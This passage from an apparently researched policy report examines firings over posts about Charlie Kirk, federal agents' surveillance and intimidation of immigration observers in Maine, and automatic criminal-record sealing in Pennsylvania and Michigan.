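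Employers have also won. Lauren Stokes, an assistant in the University of Mississippi's fundraising office who had shared a post attacking Kirk, sued the university's chancellor, but her suit was dismissed. Fundraisers depend on donors' goodwill, so public anger is a more plausible threat to their work than to a survey of seabirds. A fired University of Arkansas professor was still in court in November, according to The College Fix's *Fired U. Arkansas professor continues legal battle over online comments* (2026). Monica Meeks, an army veteran whom a Tennessee state department had fired over a comment on a friend's post, was also still in court at last report. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organisation, filed her suit in December 2025, according to its own account (FIRE, 2025).

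Ten paid settlements are very few compared with more than 600 punishments, though some of those were only investigations. In Iowa, Little Village counted at least ten public employees who had been fired or disciplined, and two of them had won six-figure sums by early summer. People who sue have usually found a lawyer or an advocacy group that expects to win, so their results are a poor guide to the chances of people who never sued.

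### Private employees

The First Amendment does not stop a private company from firing someone for a Facebook post. In every state except Montana, a private employer can fire a worker for any reason the law does not specifically forbid, unless a contract prevents it. Federal law forbids firing someone for race, sex or religion, among other things, but not for political opinion. It also protects workers who act together over pay and working conditions, but a remark about Kirk would rarely qualify. Every resolved case NPR knew of in June 2026 involved a former employee of a public body. In November, Emory, a private university in Georgia, was still asking a court to dismiss a suit similar to the one in Arkansas.

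A private employee may have a constitutional claim if officials coerced the employer into punishing them, but not if the employer simply feared bad publicity. The Supreme Court held unanimously in 2024 that officials may not coerce private parties into punishing speech the officials dislike. Vance's advice to call employers was probably persuasion rather than coercion. A regulator who threatens a company's licence would come much closer to coercion, and the Federal Communications Commission openly pressed the broadcaster ABC to suspend the comedian Jimmy Kimmel over his remarks after the killing.

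The remaining protection comes from state law, which varies widely. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh found in a 2012 survey that about half of Americans lived in places where some statute protected private employees' speech or political activity from their employers. Connecticut comes closest to extending the First Amendment to private workplaces, except where the speech seriously interferes with the job or with working relationships. Colorado and North Dakota generally protect lawful activity off the premises, with exceptions for the employer's business interests. California protects political activity, which its Supreme Court read broadly in 1979 to include advocacy for gay rights. New York's protection for political activity is much narrower and covers mainly running for office, campaigning for a candidate and raising money for a party.

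Utah, where Kirk died, joined the states with stronger protections after Volokh's survey. Since 2015, state law has barred employers from firing people for lawfully expressing political convictions outside work, unless the expression directly conflicts with essential business interests.

Under such a law, a dispute over a Kirk post would probably depend on whether the post was political. Kimberly Hunt, who worked in human resources for an Arizona construction firm, made a video about Kirk's statements on transgender people and Muslims and said his children were better off without him. An employer could say it fired her for cruelty to a bereaved family, and she could reply that the whole video was about his politics. Arizona has no broad law of this kind, so she never had the chance to test that argument. She raised more than $88,000 through crowdfunding instead, far more than most dismissed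 workers could expect.

Unemployment insurance offers private employees a smaller protection that does not depend on free speech rights. States deny benefits to people fired for misconduct connected with their work, so the official ruling on a claim has to decide whether a post written at home, with no mention of the employer, counts as such misconduct. Workers can qualify for benefits even if the firing was lawful. The benefits typically replace about half of wages, up to a cap, for no more than six months in most states. Employers have some reason to contest claims, because those whose former workers draw more benefits usually pay higher taxes.

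### The case for letting employers choose

Opponents of off-duty speech laws argue that employers and co-workers have freedom too, including the freedom to choose their company. A small shop where five people share a counter all day may become unbearable if one of them has publicly cheered a murder. If customers leave, the owner loses business over somebody else's remark. Some organisations also rely on their staff to express their views. A gun-control charity could hardly keep a spokesman who spent his evenings campaigning against gun control, and the Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right of this sort for groups that exist to express a view when it ruled for the Boy Scouts in 2000.

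The argument is much weaker for an airline or a supermarket chain. In 1984 the Court rejected a law firm's claim that freedom of association let it ignore the ban on sex discrimination, and ordinary businesses have operated under such bans for decades. Large employers also have a self-interested reason to want a rule against firing people over posts. An airline that legally can't fire someone over a post can tell angry callers so, which leaves them little reason to call. Without the rule, each employer that refuses stands out, and giving in is the easiest way to end the calls.

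But a law cannot protect only sympathetic workers. The statute that saved Vaughn's job at a private nursery would also protect a colleague who posted contempt for immigrants, and parents of immigrant children might reasonably object. Connecticut's exception for speech that damages working relationships is meant to address this, but it again requires weighing disruption, which allows a heckler's veto. A narrower exception, for speech that shows a person would treat the people in their care unfairly or dangerously, would be better, and it would have covered few of the posts about Kirk.

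### Whether protection changes behaviour

Aaron Terr of FIRE told Jarrett that the settlements should deter similar violations by other public employers. David Keating of the Institute for Free Speech hoped for a "teachable moment", according to McDowell News' *THE PRICE OF FREE SPEECH*. It is too early to say whether public employers will react differently the next time a killing or a war sets off a similar campaign. The settlements are also a weaker deterrent than they look, since public bodies usually cover the costs of officials whom workers sue, and the officials who gave in to pressure in September 2025 spared themselves trouble at the time.

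Better evidence comes from workplace complaints. The accounting scholars Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied American states that made unemployment benefits more generous at different times. Workers lose less income from being fired when benefits are higher, so if fear of dismissal keeps people quiet, more of them should speak up. After benefits rose, workers did file more safety complaints with the federal workplace-safety agency. No law against retaliation had changed, so the study suggests that people consider how they would pay the rent as well as their legal protections.

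Legal protection seems to help as well. Matthew Johnson, Daniel Schwab and Patrick Koval compared states before and after their courts allowed workers to sue over retaliatory firings, and found that workplaces became safer. Employers apparently had more reason to fix a problem once they could no longer silence a complaint by firing the person who made it.

Easy protection can also cause problems. Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider ran a laboratory experiment in which participants played employers, employees and prosecutors. When employees could get protection just by claiming to believe that something was wrong, they made more reports, but more of these were false. Prosecutors then had less reason to investigate any report, and employers had less reason to avoid wrongdoing. The problem shrank when protection required evidence of actual wrongdoing. It matters less for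 political speech, because a post about Kirk does not make an accusation that someone must then investigate.

None of the three studies is about politics, and most people approve of a worker reporting a missing guardrail. But the studies agree that people's willingness to speak depends on what they expect to happen afterwards, and that institutions can change that expectation without hiding who spoke.

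### Compensation or prevention

Brown waited eight months for her settlement, and Santos waited a year after her dismissal. Lawyers received more than two-fifths of Brown's settlement. She did not get her job back and had struggled to find other work because the agency that fired her also regulates her field. "All I wanted was my job back," she said. Shirinian, whose settlement bars her from returning to the university, called the money "not actual justice", according to Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Fired UT Professor Calling Settlement 'Not Actual Justice'* (2026). Swierc was still looking for work in June.

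Most of the people who kept their jobs had access to a procedure that worked faster than a full lawsuit. NewsNation's *State employees fired over Charlie Kirk posts inundate courts* reports that a federal judge temporarily reinstated an art professor at the University of South Dakota within weeks, and that he then kept his post. He received no damages, but he needed them much less because he still had his job. Ruhtenberg appealed under Iowa's civil service rules and was back at work in about nine weeks, half a year before her federal suit ended. In Michael's case, Fortune (2026) reported, Austin Peay's president admitted that the university had not followed its own process for dismissing a tenured professor, which exists partly to make a university deliberate before it acts.

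Early court orders are hard to get in most employment cases. A judge has to find that the worker will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and courts usually regard lost wages as repairable. Free-speech cases meet the harm requirement more easily, because judges treat the loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable in itself. People who work for private firms can seldom get an early order on either basis.

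Delay may therefore be the cheapest safeguard to copy. Clemson went from defending free speech to firing Bregy in four days, and it later rescinded the dismissal. Texas moved more slowly. Morath's agency received 350 complaints about teachers and investigated at least 280, and by April 2026 the state had dismissed all but two, according to testimony that Texas Monthly reported and Baptist News Global repeated. The comparison is loose, because Texas was deciding whether to act against teachers at state level and some local districts had already fired people. The investigations must also have frightened many teachers. Still, if employers had to wait 30 days after the first complaint before dismissing anyone for off-duty speech, and had to give the worker a chance to answer, much of the anger would pass. The wait would cost an employer with a real grievance a month's wages.

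No rule for employers would have protected people from harassment by strangers. Julie Strebe, a sheriff's deputy in Salem, Missouri, lost her job over comments such as "Empathy is not owed to oppressors." She put five cameras on her house and now buys petrol only at night to avoid her neighbours. At least two other people planned to sell their homes. A caller told Karen Leader, a professor in Florida, that he knew where she worked and would come to her home once he found it.

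Reuters found that scores of people who had criticised Kirk deleted their posts or locked their accounts. Hunt, who received crowdfunding, felt emboldened, and Brown has started to speak out online again. Ruhtenberg won a formal decision, damages and her job back, but she no longer discusses politics on Facebook.

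## Immigration observers identified by federal agents in Maine

Most of the people punished for posts about Charlie Kirk had posted under their own names. In Maine in January 2026, federal agents started with a stranger's face or licence plate and could look up who the person was.

On 20 January the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced Operation Catch of the Day, an immigration operation in Maine with a list of 1,400 people to arrest. Residents drove out to watch and film. Four residents say that agents responded by recording them, or their car, and threatening to list them as domestic terrorists. They are suing DHS and several of its agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), in *Hilton v. Mullin*. The federal appeals court that covers Maine has held since 2011 that the First Amendment protects filming officers at work in public, though officers can limit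 it if they reasonably conclude that it is interfering with their duties.

### Filmed in a car park

The observers' story comes mainly from the *First Amended Class Action Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), written by Protect Democracy, the non-profit group that represents them. It is one side's account, but two of the women filmed their encounters, and the judge has accepted that the videos confirm what happened to them.

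Elinor Hilton, an artist, drove to a Home Depot in South Portland on 21 January after hearing of a possible operation there. She parked several rows from the agents and began filming. Within a minute an agent was filming her face, her car and its licence plate, and another later held his phone about six inches from her face. She obeyed each order not to come closer. One agent told her that she would be on a domestic terrorist watchlist if she kept coming to "things like this". The agent also said that agents would come to her house that night, and she slept somewhere else.

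Two days later Colleen Fagan, a social worker, filmed agents outside an apartment complex. Two masked men with no visible names walked up to her. One filmed her face while the other recorded her licence plate. She said that recording was not illegal, and the man who had filmed the plate replied, "Exactly, that's what we're doing." When she asked why he was taking her information, he said "we have a nice little database" and told her that she was now considered a domestic terrorist.

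On the operation's first morning, Polyxenia Pantos, an occupational therapist, stopped on the way to work, took photographs for about five minutes from at least ten feet away, and left without speaking to an agent. Pantos was driving a car that belonged to Carlyn Williams, Pantos's spouse. About five hours later, Williams got a call from a withheld number that lasted about a minute. The caller said he was from DHS, asked whether anyone else drove her car, and advised her to discourage her spouse from stopping again, because people who did so might end up on a domestic terrorism watchlist.

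Agents also went to observers' homes. Erin Cavallaro, a member of a local school committee, was following an ICE vehicle when she realised the driver was leading her to her own house, where he honked his horn. Liz McLellan found several agents outside her home. One told her, "We know you live right here," and she sent her children to stay elsewhere. Within days, Maine's attorney general and the ACLU of Maine each set up a way to report misconduct by immigration officers, according to The Maine Monitor's *ICE observers say immigration agents tried to intimidate them*.

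DHS had reasons to take an interest in these people. ICE said that activists were making an organised effort to thwart its arrests, and some observers, including McLellan, followed agents' cars. An agent being followed by a stranger may sensibly note the licence plate. The man who said "Exactly" was right that anyone may film in a public place. But he wore a mask, and his recording of Fagan could lead to her name and address, so filming each other did not give them the reciprocal transparency that David Brin describes.

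### What an agent's phone can look up

ICE and Customs and Border Protection began using an app called Mobile Fortify in May 2025. An agent photographs a face, and the app searches about 200 million images in several government databases for a match. If it finds one, it displays a name and biographical details. By January 2026 agents had used it in the field more than 100,000 times, according to Protect Democracy.

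Few rules limit what happens to the photos. A DHS privacy assessment of the app stated that ICE gives people no opportunity to decline. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), DHS keeps every photo taken with the app for 15 years, along with where the agent took it. It stores them in the Automated Targeting System, which it uses to screen travellers. If an agent had used the app on an observer in January 2026, DHS could still have the photo in January 2041, whether or not the observer had done anything wrong.

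ICE has also treated matches as stronger evidence than most police forces do. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees DHS, said ICE officials had described a match as a definitive determination of someone's status that an officer could trust over a birth certificate.

Identifying people by their licence plates is easier still. With another app, Mobile Companion, an agent can scan a plate and see where cameras have previously recorded the car. The app also shows data from commercial brokers, which can include the owner's phone number, address, associates and social media activity. Agents can put a plate on a watchlist and get an alert whenever a camera on the national network records it.

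Nobody has shown that agents ran a face search on any of the four plaintiffs. At a hearing in March, the lawyers for Hilton and Fagan conceded that they did not know whether the agents had filmed on their own phones or government ones, or whether they had run the pictures through either app. In Williams's case, the car's license plate was probably enough to find the couple. The caller asked for the car's owner, who had not been there, and then tried to find out who had been. A ban on face recognition would not have protected them, though it might protect someone who came on foot.

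### DHS's own limits

DHS was already subject to strict written limits on collecting this information. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person allows it or the record falls within an authorised law-enforcement activity. A 2019 DHS memorandum applied the same principle to its staff and listed protests among the things they should not record. It too made an exception, for information relevant to a law that DHS enforces, and an agent who thinks observers are obstructing arrests will believe the exception applies.

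The department could also easily neglect these limits. When Hilton and Fagan sued, on 23 February, DHS's website described the 2019 memorandum as archived and possibly out of date. On 10 March government lawyers cited the department's policy of protecting such activity in opposing the women's request for an emergency order. Three days later the warning was gone from the website, according to Protect Democracy. In a separate 2023 directive, DHS had promised not to use face recognition to target people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. By February the directive had disappeared from the department's online library.

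### Why the judge refused an emergency order

Hilton and Fagan asked the court to stop DHS from collecting, keeping or sharing their personal data because they act as observers, and from threatening or otherwise retaliating against them. DHS replied that the agents had made "empty threats" that broke its policy. ICE and its investigative branch had searched their databases and found neither woman in them. Supervisors had reminded agents not to tell people they would go on a list for exercising their rights, and the official overseeing the operation said he did not condone what had happened to Fagan.

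Judge John Woodcock denied the women's request on 23 March. He found too little evidence that the database existed, that it contained their details, or that agents were following an unwritten policy. He compared their case with one in Los Angeles, where a judge had found such a policy after reading detailed statements from nearly 50 journalists, observers and protesters, whereas Hilton and Fagan had submitted two statements. Supreme Court precedent also requires anyone seeking an order against future conduct to show a real and immediate threat, which a past wrong does not prove. Since DHS said it had corrected its agents, Woodcock could not conclude that they would repeat their conduct.

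He also thought the proposed order was too vague, because agents would have to guess what he would count as peaceful observation. The order protected only two people, so he asked how agents would recognise them. An order like this works only if every agent can identify the people it shields from identification.

Woodcock wrote that he was not condoning the agents' conduct. He saw an important difference between a few agents breaking the rules, whom the agency could retrain or discipline, and an agency suppressing speech as a matter of policy. He could not yet tell which he was dealing with. He noted that DHS had been careful not to claim that it had no database of protesters, and had said only that these two women were not in one. In February, the head of ICE denied to Congress that such a list existed, but Reuters reported the same day that two ICE officials had confirmed that one did.

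The plaintiffs argue that whether the database was real matters less than it seems, because the agents either punished them by adding them to it or invented it to scare them off. A person who hears the threat can't tell which is true and will probably behave the same way in both cases.

### What the plaintiffs learned from discovery

On 16 March, the day Woodcock heard arguments, Pantos and Williams were driving home from an anniversary trip to Quebec. Border officers took their phones and car keys and held them for about an hour. They were in Pantos's car, but an officer asked about Williams's car, its registration and its licence plate, though neither had mentioned it. Both joined the lawsuit in April. They suspected that a record existed, but they could prove it only through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents and let the other question its witnesses.

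According to Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), filed on 2 October, Williams was stopped at the border because the agent who had phoned her, identified only as J.C., had given her a classification in an investigative database. The classification is blacked out in the public copy. The motion says that J.C. also meant to create a record for Hilton but failed, and that he did create records for other people who had been watching at the Home Depot, on the ground that they were "professional protestors".

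If this is right, DHS's March statement was accurate but misleading. DHS had searched the databases for Hilton and Fagan, who were not in them, and nobody had asked about Williams. But the agent who made one of the threats had carried it out.

The motion also includes passages of testimony that the plaintiffs' lawyers chose. An official testifying on the department's behalf said that agents who lead observers to their homes are acting "within their scope", and that threatening someone with a terrorist designation could be an appropriate technique. When one team reported what it was doing with some observers, the operation's command centre replied, "Take em home." Agents also testified that a senior official had briefed them to let the public exercise its First Amendment rights but to expect agitators. They understood that they should arrest people who impeded them, in some cases after one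 warning.

The plaintiffs say that DHS disciplined nobody, and that in June an agent led Hilton to the address on her driving licence and deliberately stopped outside. About three months earlier, DHS had told the court that it had reminded its agents of the rules. Discovery covered agents from only two of the 24 ICE teams in Maine, so it cannot show how common such conduct was.

The government has asked the court to dismiss the case. Its full answer to the October motion is hard to assess because both sides' filings contain sealed or heavily redacted material. The government's reasons for secrecy are also largely secret. The Portland Press Herald, a local newspaper, asked the court on 23 October to open the filings, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Portland Press Herald fights for transparency in lawsuit challenging federal immigration surveillance* (2026).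 As of late November, Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026) listed no ruling on the requested injunction. The latest order it listed, from 3 September, settled disputes about discovery, including how far the plaintiffs could rely on the First Amendment to withhold their own information from the government.

That dispute points to a weakness in using lawsuits to find out what records an agency holds. To learn what DHS held on them, the observers had to spend months in court and answer DHS's demands for information. A Norwegian, by contrast, can log in to a website and see who has looked up her tax figures. Williams's only clues were a phone call and an odd question at the border, and someone who gets no such clues has no reason to sue. Asking the agency directly rarely helps, because federal law lets agencies exempt law-enforcement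 databases from people's right to see their own records, and DHS has exempted several.

### What the plaintiffs want the court to order

The October motion seeks a narrower order than the one Woodcock refused. In February the plaintiffs wanted to stop DHS from collecting their data. None of their four current requests would prevent an agent from filming a face or scanning a plate. The requests concern linking, judging and acting, not identification.

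One request is that DHS archive Williams's entries in two databases, remove her classification and not restore it without an independent, lawful reason. This would cut the link between her identity and the classification, so an officer who scanned her passport should no longer see it, much as an employer does not see a sealed conviction. It would not help the "professional protestors" at the Home Depot, who are not plaintiffs and may not know that their records exist.

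The plaintiffs also want a ban on any adverse action against them based on information that agents collected because of protected activity. This use limit would cover another detention at the border, or the loss of Williams's place in a programme that gives approved travellers quicker airport screening. Violations would be hard to prove because the officer who acts is usually not the one who collected the information, and may see a flag with no explanation. The ban would be much easier to enforce if DHS had to note in each record why an agent had created it.

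Agents would be barred altogether from threatening the plaintiffs with a terrorist watchlist or leading them to their homes in retaliation for observing or recording agents. These bans also apply to action, but they are needed because an agent can do either with only a name or an address and no record. They answer Woodcock's complaint about vagueness rather well, since an agent may be unsure whether a photograph counts as retaliation but knows when he is leading someone to her home.

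Finally, the court's decision would go to every agent working on immigration operations in Maine. This would affect their judgment, since agents who had been told to expect agitators would also learn what a judge considers lawful observing. DHS's reminder apparently did not prevent the visit to Hilton's address in June. A court's decision might influence agents more, especially if it came with an order that officials could be held in contempt for violating.

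The form of the order matters more here than it did for workers fired by public employers, because federal agents are much harder to sue for damages. In *Egbert v. Boule*, a 2022 case about a border patrol agent, the Supreme Court held that people cannot sue federal officers for damages under the Constitution when the officers retaliate against their speech. An observer can sometimes sue the government for an ordinary wrong such as assault, but a threat about a database seldom counts as one. Without an injunction, most observers would have no remedy for what happened to them and no way to stop it from happening again.

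### Other observers' cases

A judge in Ohio acted much faster. Sean Moorman, a volunteer ICE observer in Springfield, said that on 21 August an officer put a phone in his face. Later that day officers repeatedly blocked his car in a restaurant car park, then led him to his home, where his wife was alone. She hid with a baseball bat while one of them photographed the couple's vehicles. Moorman sued on the evening of 1 September, and the court heard arguments the next afternoon. By the end of the week Judge Michael Newman had temporarily barred the officers from threatening, intimidating or retaliating against him without a legitimate law-enforcement purpose, according to Reason magazine.

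Newman's order is about as broad as the wording Woodcock thought unworkable. The cases differed mainly in the government's response. In Maine it submitted a policy and sworn statements from supervisors. In Ohio its lawyer contradicted none of Moorman's facts, could not explain why officers had led him home, and asked for two more weeks. Moorman had also described a series of incidents over two days, the last less than two weeks old, which made a repeat more plausible. But Newman's order protected one man, and a temporary restraining order normally lasts only a couple of weeks unless the court extends it.

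Broader orders tend to be vulnerable on appeal. In Minnesota a judge barred federal agents from retaliating against peaceful protesters, but an appeals court suspended the order early in 2026, relying on a 2025 Supreme Court decision that stops judges from issuing orders to protect everyone in the country. Hilton and her fellow plaintiffs are trying to avoid that problem by asking the court to let them represent a class of everyone in Maine whose data DHS collects because they observed its operations.

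Common Cause, which campaigns for government accountability, and an observer named Michael Khalili are challenging the practice nationally. Khalili had filmed agents in Minneapolis, and they photographed his face and licence plate on several occasions. He then lost his membership of Global Entry, which lets pre-approved travellers through border control faster, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Defending Constitutional Observers Against Federal Retaliation*. The order of events suggests a connection but does not prove one. Revoking membership is a convenient way to punish someone, because it is a privilege that DHS can withdraw without a trial, and few judges would regard longer waits at the border as an emergency.

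Three labour unions are suing DHS and the State Department over a different kind of surveillance. They allege that the government searches social media for opinions it dislikes, mainly among foreign visitors and students, and uses what it finds in immigration decisions. The unions' members speak online, so language models matter more to them than face search. On 1 October Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the suit, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group (EFF, 2026). The ruling only allows the case to go ahead.

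### Who may hide their face

None of the agents whom Fagan and Hilton met has had to answer to them by name. In a related case, another Maine man sued over agents who had stopped him on 22 January. The Maine Monitor's *Lawsuit names 2 ICE agents who allegedly threatened observer* reports that a court filing in September publicly named two of them for the first time. Identifying those two agents took eight months and a lawsuit, whereas DHS had gone from a licence plate to the owner's mobile phone in about five hours.

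California tried to change this in September 2025 with two laws. One barred most officers, including federal agents, from covering their faces on duty, with exceptions such as undercover work and medical masks. The other required officers out of uniform to display their agency and a name or badge number. The federal government sued. In February 2026 a district judge blocked the mask ban for federal agents because it exempted state police and so treated federal officers worse, though she was not convinced that agents needed masks to do their work. She left the identification rule in place, but in April an appeals court blocked it for federal agents too while the case continued, reasoning that a state may not directly regulate how the federal government carries out its functions.

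If that reasoning stands, a state cannot solve the problem by writing a fairer law, and the decision is up to Congress or DHS. Since 2021, Congress has required federal officers responding to a civil disturbance to show their agency and either their name or another unique identifier. But an arrest in a car park with six people watching may not count as a civil disturbance.

The agencies say masks protect agents and their families from doxing, the publication of their names and addresses. DHS uses the term much more broadly. A spokeswoman said in 2025 that filming ICE officers and posting the footage was doxing, according to OPB's *A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers* (2026), and the attorney general later listed doxing law enforcement as a form of domestic terrorism. On that view, most of what the observers in Maine did would be suspect.

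The underlying worry is reasonable, though, and face search makes it stronger. Anyone with a clear picture of an unmasked agent can upload it to PimEyes, and masks no longer offer complete protection. In 2025 an activist in the Netherlands told Politico that he and his volunteers had named at least 20 masked ICE officials by using AI to reconstruct their faces and then searching for the results. A reconstructed face is partly a guess, so the method could expose someone who has never worked for ICE.

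A badge number would serve the public better than a bare face. An observer could quote it in a complaint and a judge could order DHS to identify the agent, so agents would not be anonymous, but a stranger could not use it to find an agent's home. This would depend on DHS taking complaints seriously, and its record in Maine gives some reason to doubt that it would.

### How many people stay away

By October, Williams and Pantos had stopped observing, according to Protect Democracy, while Hilton and Fagan did less of it or took precautions. Hilton parks several blocks from her home so that agents will not connect her car with it, and she no longer signs her art. Pantos, who had considered watching the police a duty, feared that it had endangered the couple's foster child and the families of the children Pantos treats.

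American courts are reluctant to count such fear as an injury. In *Laird v. Tatum*, in 1972, the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by people who said the Army's monitoring of protests had discouraged them from speaking, because they could not show any other specific harm. Hilton and Fagan faced a similar rule. Their lawyer told Judge Woodcock that they had passed up opportunities to observe but had not put these into evidence. Woodcock replied that subjective fears would not have been enough anyway. The plaintiffs have since documented threats, a border stop and a record, which puts them in a better position than most people who have stayed at home.

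The best-known measurement of people quietly giving something up is a 2016 study of what people read on Wikipedia, by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. Penney looked at how often people had viewed 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, which he chose using DHS's list of words to watch for on social media. Views had been rising before the revelations. They then fell by between 20% and 30%, depending on the method, and kept declining until the data ended in August 2014.

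Reading about terrorism is legal, and these readers did not know that anyone would study them, so the result is hard to dismiss as people merely saying they had changed their behavior. The evidence about what caused the drop is weaker, because interest in such topics follows the news and Penney could not see who had stopped reading or why. He did compare the trend with other groups of articles, which did not show the same drop.

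People report much larger effects when asked. In a later survey of about 1,200 American adults, Penney found that roughly six in ten would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online if they knew that the government was monitoring them. The two figures measure different things, since writing exposes a person more than reading does. But it is also easy to say in a survey that you would be careful, and people may forget about the monitoring once it is out of the news.

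The same caution applies to face recognition. In a 2019 survey of just over a thousand Londoners for the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the city's mayor, 38% of those aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where the police were using live face recognition. If they did, most demonstrations would be much smaller. But the survey did not measure what people went on to do, and young people were only a small part of the sample.

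Long exposure to surveillance seems to change behaviour. The economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared neighbouring counties on either side of old district borders in the former East Germany, because the secret police had recruited more informers per person in some districts. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted others less and were less likely to vote. East Germans risked prison or their careers, so we can infer little about Maine from the size of the effect, but the effect lasted for many years after the secret police were gone.

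Millions of Americans still joined the "No Kings" marches against President Trump in October 2025, although ICE had already been using Mobile Fortify for months. Large crowds may feel safe because no agency could plausibly punish everyone in them. Observers lack that protection because they have to watch arrests at short notice, alone or nearly so. Hilton was the only observer in the car park when the agents told her about the watchlist. Threatening a few dozen people could therefore end observation in a whole town without visibly shrinking the next march.

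## Automatic sealing of criminal records in Pennsylvania and Michigan

Carlyn Williams is asking a court to make DHS put away a record that she could confirm only by suing. About one in three American adults has a criminal record, according to Brookings' *Clean slate laws boost the economy and public safety* (2026), and most people who wanted theirs sealed have also had to ask a court. Since 2018, a growing number of states have sealed many of these records automatically.

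Sealing a record closes it to most viewers, while expunging it means deleting it or setting it aside, though states use the words differently. When Michigan "sets aside" a conviction, the public can no longer see it, but the police keep a copy. Pennsylvania hides sealed records from most employers, landlords and schools but lets police and judges read them. Sealing affects the second of the four steps, which is linking a person to a record.

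### How a record reaches an employer

A criminal record usually starts when a prosecutor charges someone and the court opens a file that the public can read. The file normally stays public even if the prosecutor drops the case. Background-check companies collect these files from many courts, match them to people by name and other details, and sell reports to employers. Employers can also request a fingerprint check of police records, which shows arrests that never led to a charge, but most ordinary employers rely on name searches.

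In *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, Agan, Garin and colleagues (2024) asked 806 Americans with hiring experience about criminal record checks at their firms. For entry-level jobs, 68% said the firm checked criminal records. Among those who knew how the checks worked, 77% could name the company that ran them, and only 4% said the firm ran the checks itself.

The researchers then asked 505 other hiring professionals to imagine learning of a criminal charge just before offering someone a job. If the person had been convicted of felony theft one to three years earlier, 14% said they would still hire them. If the conviction was eight to ten years old, 76% said they would. Even a misdemeanor drug charge that had not led to a conviction put off about 40% of them if it was one to three years old. These answers were hypothetical, and people may describe themselves as more forgiving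 than they are. But earlier experiments that sent employers applications from invented people also found that a criminal record, even a misdemeanor arrest with no conviction, reduced replies.

### What a clean slate law changes

Most states let people petition a court to hide an old conviction. In *Chasing a Clean Slate*, Lageson and Corda (2024) trace the policy to the 1950s, when its supporters saw privacy as a key to rehabilitation. Petitioning is hard work. In Michigan, the instructions had 11 steps, including getting fingerprints, collecting records and visiting a police station and a courthouse. Applicants paid about $100, plus the cost of travel and time off work, and a judge could still refuse.

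Under a clean slate law, the state searches its own files for eligible records and seals them. Pennsylvania passed the first such law in 2018. It covered every charge that had not ended in a conviction, with no waiting period, and certain low-level convictions after ten years. The state has since sealed nearly 40 million records belonging to more than 1.2 million people. Utah then passed its own law. Republicans controlled both states' legislatures, and the bills passed with very little dissent.

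In *Algorithmic Justice*, Chen, Lageson and Adams count 13 states and Washington, D.C. whose laws meet the criteria of the Clean Slate Initiative, which campaigns for such laws. Altogether, 27 states have at least one provision for clearing records automatically.

Michigan passed its law in 2020 and began automatic sealing in April 2023. The state had been granting 2,000 to 3,000 petitions a year. By March 2025 it had automatically set aside nearly 1.5 million convictions belonging to 953,346 people, according to Detroit Future City's *Michigan's Automatic Expungement Program Assessment* (2025). The automatic route is narrower than the petition route. It excludes assaults and other serious offences, and people wait seven years for a misdemeanor and ten for a felony, compared with three to seven years for petitioners. Only 292,910 people ended up with no visible conviction, so employers could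 still find a conviction for the other two-thirds.

### The people who petitioned in Michigan

For *The Power of a Clean Slate* (Prescott and Starr, 2020), Michigan supplied the criminal histories of everyone who had received an expungement by 2011, with names removed, and matched them to wage records. In those years, only people with a single conviction qualified for expungement, and they had to go five years without a new conviction.

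Prescott and Starr followed almost 10,000 people who became eligible for expungement. Within five years, 6.5% had received one. Lawyers and advocates told the researchers that many people did not know about the law, and that others gave up on the paperwork or were afraid to walk into a police station.

Within a year of expungement, recipients' chance of having a job had risen by 13% and their average quarterly wages by about 23%, mostly because people with little or no work had found some. Within five years, police had rearrested 7.1% of recipients and courts had reconvicted 4.2%. Over a comparable two-year period, recipients had 4.7 arrests per 100 people, compared with 6.6 per 100 Michigan adults.

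But people who apply differ from people who don't. Michigan residents were especially likely to apply after losing a job or taking a wage cut, so some of them would have recovered anyway. Others may have applied because they had just decided to look hard for work. Prescott and Starr reply that earnings began to rise when the expungement was granted, not when people applied, which was typically three to six months earlier. People who applied almost as soon as they became eligible also gained nearly as much as the rest, and the eligibility date largely determined when they applied.

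These answers are good but incomplete. Someone who completes 11 steps of paperwork soon after a five-year wait is probably unusually organised, and may want a particular job that the record is blocking. *Unmarked?* (Selbin, McCrary and Epstein, 2018) had earlier found signs of similar gains, but among 235 clients of a law-school clinic who had also sought help. Expungement may well help people who want it enough to apply. To learn what it does for everyone else, researchers needed a state that sealed records whether or not people asked.

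### Court files linked to tax records

Agan and colleagues matched court files from Pennsylvania, Maryland, New Jersey and Bexar County, Texas, which includes San Antonio, to federal tax data by name, date of birth and location. Employers report each worker's wages to the tax agency, so the researchers could see who had a formal job each year. The Clean Slate Initiative paid for part of the work. The *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, a leading economics journal, published the final version in 2026.

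Agan and colleagues first measured how much work people lost after a first charge. In the appendix to the published version, they estimate that 69% of people with a first felony conviction had wages two years before it, and 59% five years after. Among people whose first charge was a misdemeanor that did not lead to a conviction, the share fell from 77% to 72%. Addiction, illness or other problems probably contributed to both the charge and the lost work. But employment fell sharply in the year of the charge and mostly stayed down, so sealing seemed to have a lot of room to raise it.

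When Pennsylvania sealed its backlog of records between June 2019 and June 2020, it left out anyone who still owed court fines or fees. Almost by accident, this allowed the first test of sealing's effect on employment, because employers could still see the similar records of the people left out. The researchers looked at young people whose only charges had ended without a conviction and compared how employment changed in the two groups between the years before the sealing and 2021. If sealing helped, employment should have risen more, or fallen less, in the group whose records the state had sealed.

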